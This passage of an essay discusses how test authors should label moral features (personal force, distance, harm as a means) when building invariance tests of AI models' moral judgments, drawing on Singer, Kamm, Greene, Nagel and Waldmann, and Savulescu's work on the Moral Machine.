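A direct survey would be cheap, though it would need wording as careful as Dabbagh's. The researchers should also ask whether force matters slightly or not at all, because a slight wrong can decide a close case.

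A test author does not have to treat force the same way in every story. Suppose the agent kills the man on the bridge for his wallet, either by pushing him or by dropping him through a trapdoor. Someone who gives force a little weight still thinks both killings are plainly wrong, so a model that condemns one and excuses the other has made a mistake even on that view. The author can score that pair now and leave only the close cases unscored.

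### Distance from a person in need

People also tend to feel less obliged to help someone far away, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) states the usual question as whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near, all else being equal.

The best-known argument that we don't have a stronger duty to help people nearby is in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while refugees were starving in East Bengal and which is the source of the drowning child story. Singer offered little defence of his claim that distance makes no moral difference, saying only that discriminating against people merely for being far away violates any principle of impartiality or equality.

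Singer did allow that nearness can be a proxy, since we may be better able to judge what a person near us needs and to provide it. But he thought relief organisations, with expert observers on the spot, could direct aid to Bengal almost as well as we could help someone on our own street. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) repeated that distance can affect how certain we are that our help will arrive, and added that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim about distance in itself.

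Kamm does dispute it. The lecture notes *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* set out her argument. In Near Alone, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond where many children are drowning. She alone sees them, and she can put the $500 in her pocket into a machine that will certainly scoop one out. In Far Alone, the children are drowning in a distant part of the same country. She alone knows about them, and the same payment will certainly save one. The children are foreigners to her in both cases. Kamm thinks that we feel a strong obligation in Near Alone but not in Far Alone, and that nearness is the reason.

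Kamm says that intuition alone cannot justify the moral relevance of distance. We also need a theory of why distance should matter, and she sketches one. Morality allows a person to give her own interests more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view. Perhaps someone who uses this permission also acquires a duty to look after what is associated with her, such as the area near her means. Kamm presents this only as a possibility, and according to the notes, it is doubtful that it amounts to a theory.

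Her argument also depends on the psychological claim that distance makes people judge the two cases differently. Nagel and Waldmann tested that claim in five experiments in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*. When they separated distance from the factors that usually vary with it, distance had no effect on how obliged people felt to help.

According to the lecture notes, Nagel and Waldmann also tested Kamm's pair of cases. People did feel slightly more obliged in Near Alone, as Kamm expected, but Nagel and Waldmann attribute this to how directly the victim's suffering impinges on the agent. The wording of the cases differs in this respect, since the visitor "sees" the near children but only "knows" about the far ones. When directness was equal, distance made no difference, in a study they describe as having considerable power to detect one.

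The finding does little to weaken Singer's argument. He wrote in 1972 that the way people in fact judge has nothing to do with the validity of his conclusion, which he derived from a general principle about preventing bad things. The finding weakens Kamm's argument more, because hers depends on a claim about what causes the intuition. Her sketch of a theory could still be true, but the intuition no longer supports it.

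Distance fails the second condition, which makes the test author's decision easier, because there is no surveyed intuition about distance itself left to override. If the invented figures from the earlier survey calculation also apply to distance, a survey would have a 0.8 chance of finding a difference if distance mattered and a 0.2 chance if it did not. Finding no difference is then four times as likely if distance is irrelevant. An author who was 0.7 confident that distance is irrelevant would become about 0.90 confident, so she can write the invariance test.

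She still has to write the pair so that, in both versions, the agent learns of the need in the same way, say by telephone, and the victim's nationality, the cost and the certainty of rescue are the same. If the story doesn't settle where money is more likely to arrive, a model may have a sensible reason to advise giving to flood victims in the next town before those overseas. Kamm's remark about the area near the agent's means suggests keeping the means in the same place too. Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments*, examined the availability of means separately.

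The author now has to question directness too, starting again at the first condition. Whether someone sees a drowning child or hears about him may be irrelevant. But seeing is usually better evidence that the need is real, so directness could be a proxy for the strength of the evidence, and Nagel and Waldmann's results don't show that people would deny its relevance.

A label for distance that holds in one kind of case may not hold in another. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* reports a study in which people made more consequentialist choices about sacrificing someone when they perceived the distance as greater, even when the act stayed the same. But in the New York and Boston experiment, moving the trapdoor's switch away from the workman made almost no difference. The evidence on distance is therefore mixed for harming people but fairly consistent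 for helping them.

### Harm as a means

The difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is the hardest of the three cases. The studies that Feltz and May combined leave little doubt that people respond to some difference between the two, but the effect is much smaller without physical contact, so the evidence only partly meets the second condition.

It does not meet the third at all. Cushman and colleagues' respondents expressed more doubt about this distinction than about contact, but they were far from denying it in general.

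Greene has a debunking argument against the distinction. He thinks that one mental system triggers automatic emotional responses to harmful actions, and that the tendency to draw the distinction is a by-product of how that system represents what an agent is doing. He grants that traditional moral philosophers can, up to a point, welcome the finding that people respond to a feature many consider highly relevant, but he advises them not to rely on it.

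Even if he is right, this undercuts the intuition and returns each author to the opinion she held before it. These opinions are far apart: an author who finds Quinn's defence of the distinction convincing might begin with a 0.2 chance that it is irrelevant, and a utilitarian with 0.95. A debunked survey cannot bring them together. So a utilitarian who writes an invariance test here is relying on her moral theory, because she has no reason from the experiments that Quinn would have to accept. An author who writes a sensitivity test would likewise be relying on Quinn's theory.

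The author can leave the feature unscored and still report its effect. They can give a model the loop case and the version in which a heavy object behind the man stops the trolley, word the two alike, and publish both approval rates. Readers may disagree about whether a difference between the rates shows respect for people or an empty distinction, but they can all use the same figures.

### Screening what the public prefers

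The five conditions rely heavily on what ordinary people say. Another approach tests people's preferences against moral theories. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) discuss the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents' preferences included sparing more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and females over males.

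Savulescu and colleagues do not think governments should simply program cars to follow these preferences, because majorities have often held prejudiced views. But they also reject ignoring the public and following moral theory, because no theory is generally accepted and the theories depend on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also influenced by framing effects. Relying on theory would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

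Their proposal has two steps. The first is to screen the data, which they also call laundering. Researchers should make sure that answers do not depend on the order or wording of the questions, that respondents understand the issue and have time to reflect, and that the sample represents the whole population. The Moral Machine's respondents chose to take part and were mostly young men, but none of the six personal characteristics the survey recorded, such as age, income and religious views, reversed any of the main preferences.

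They would also correct what people say by looking at what people do, which is a doubtful check on moral judgments. In earlier research by the Moral Machine group, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives, but they were more willing to buy a car that protected its own passengers. This shows that people may not buy the car they approve of, but it isn't evidence that they misjudged or misreported which car is morally better.

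The second step compares the screened preferences with the main moral theories. Savulescu and colleagues use three: a Kantian view on which human dignity requires equal treatment, utilitarianism, and contractualism, which is based on what people would choose if they did not know which person in the situation they would be. They would dismiss a preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

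They were thinking about policy, but their results match the three choices a test writer has. All three theories reject sex as a reason for sparing someone, so a test writer can include an invariance test for it. Utilitarianism and contractualism both favour saving the greater number, as does the public, and this agreement supports a sensitivity test. (A strict Kantian might toss a coin between one person and five, but in a study they cite, only two of 109 people chose to.) They leave age and disability to further deliberation and research, partly because it is disputed how far disability reduces well-being. A test writer should leave both unscored.

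She might have another reason to test for age. Savulescu and colleagues report that a German government ethics commission prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, when a driverless car cannot avoid an accident. A company could use an invariance test to check that its cars comply without claiming that age is morally irrelevant. It should not describe a failed test as a moral inconsistency.

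Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. This is a serious problem for a government, which has to allow or forbid something, but less so for a test designer, who can decline to score the feature. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect seems to be such a case, since Kantians often defend it and utilitarians reject it.

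Personal force is a harder case because their method and the five conditions seem to conflict. None of the three theories gives any obvious role to the agent's muscles, so the method appears to dismiss the intuition before people have denied that force matters. If such agreement between rival theories were twice as likely when force is irrelevant, it would raise an author's credence that force is irrelevant from 0.7 to 0.82, just over the threshold. But an author who has read Greene and Berker has probably already counted this agreement in the 0.7. General theories also describe acts in a few broad terms, so they would probably leave out force even if it mattered a little. It is therefore safer to ask people whether force matters before dismissing the intuition.

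The question should ask people for their reasons. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare this method with referendums and object that a vote often gives only a coarse result that does not capture the reasoning behind people's preferences. A survey that collects only yes-or-no verdicts on trolley cases has the same fault.

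### Whether the author's theory is built into the test

A critic may say that these precautions miss the main problem, which is that an author who accepts a debunking argument, labels the feature irrelevant and fails models for responding to it has put her own moral theory into the test and then presents the results as a measure of consistency. Kilov and colleagues recommend invariance tests for fields in which the right answers are hard to specify but "relevant and irrelevant features can be separated by design". A foul smell is easy to separate from a moral problem in this way, but whether it is morally relevant that harm is used as a means is the very question in dispute.

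Berker makes a similar complaint, that Greene's argument begs the question. Greene replies that an assumption is not question-begging if nearly everyone shares it, and that consequentialists and deontologists alike would find it hard to argue that force matters. The reply is sound in principle, and it suggests that a test's author can check a label by imagining a consistent defender of each main theory taking the test.

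A utilitarian approves of both the pole and the trapdoor, and passes. Kamm should condemn both, because Joe uses the workman's body either way, so she passes too. The label for force is therefore neutral between them. On the loop case and the heavy-object case, a utilitarian passes again, but someone who accepts the principle of double effect may fail. Some Kantians similarly fail on Lee and colleagues' pair about the injured deer. The labels for these two pairs therefore favor some moral theories over others, whatever the author intended.

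The check protects only people whose views some philosopher has worked out. Someone who thinks being overpowered is a small extra wrong would fail the test for force in a close case, though she might defend her view well if asked. The requirement that people themselves deny the feature's relevance is meant to protect her.

A test author who defers to a survey still builds in a moral view. If she follows the Moral Machine's respondents, for instance, she will fail models that do not favour females. This is a good argument against following surveys blindly, but it doesn't excuse a disputed label, because she can leave a feature unscored without endorsing either side.

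Labels that seem harmless individually may also amount to a moral theory when combined. Suppose an author labels five features irrelevant: force, touch, harm as a means, the difference between doing and allowing, and whether the agent has made a promise. A model that passes all five tests can respond to little except outcomes. If the author is 85 per cent sure of each label, each exceeds the 0.8 threshold, but if the labels are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. They are probably not independent, since consequentialism supports them all, and if it is wrong, several of them are likely to be wrong together.

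An author can reduce this danger by asking people with opposing moral views to approve each label. Complete agreement between two experts, which Kilov and colleagues' experts nearly reached, is reassuring only if they would have disagreed about a partisan label. The author should also publish the result for each feature separately, with the evidence for its label, so that a reader who rejects one label can disregard that result and keep the others. If she publishes only a total score, a developer who trains a model to raise it will adopt all her labels without considering any of them.
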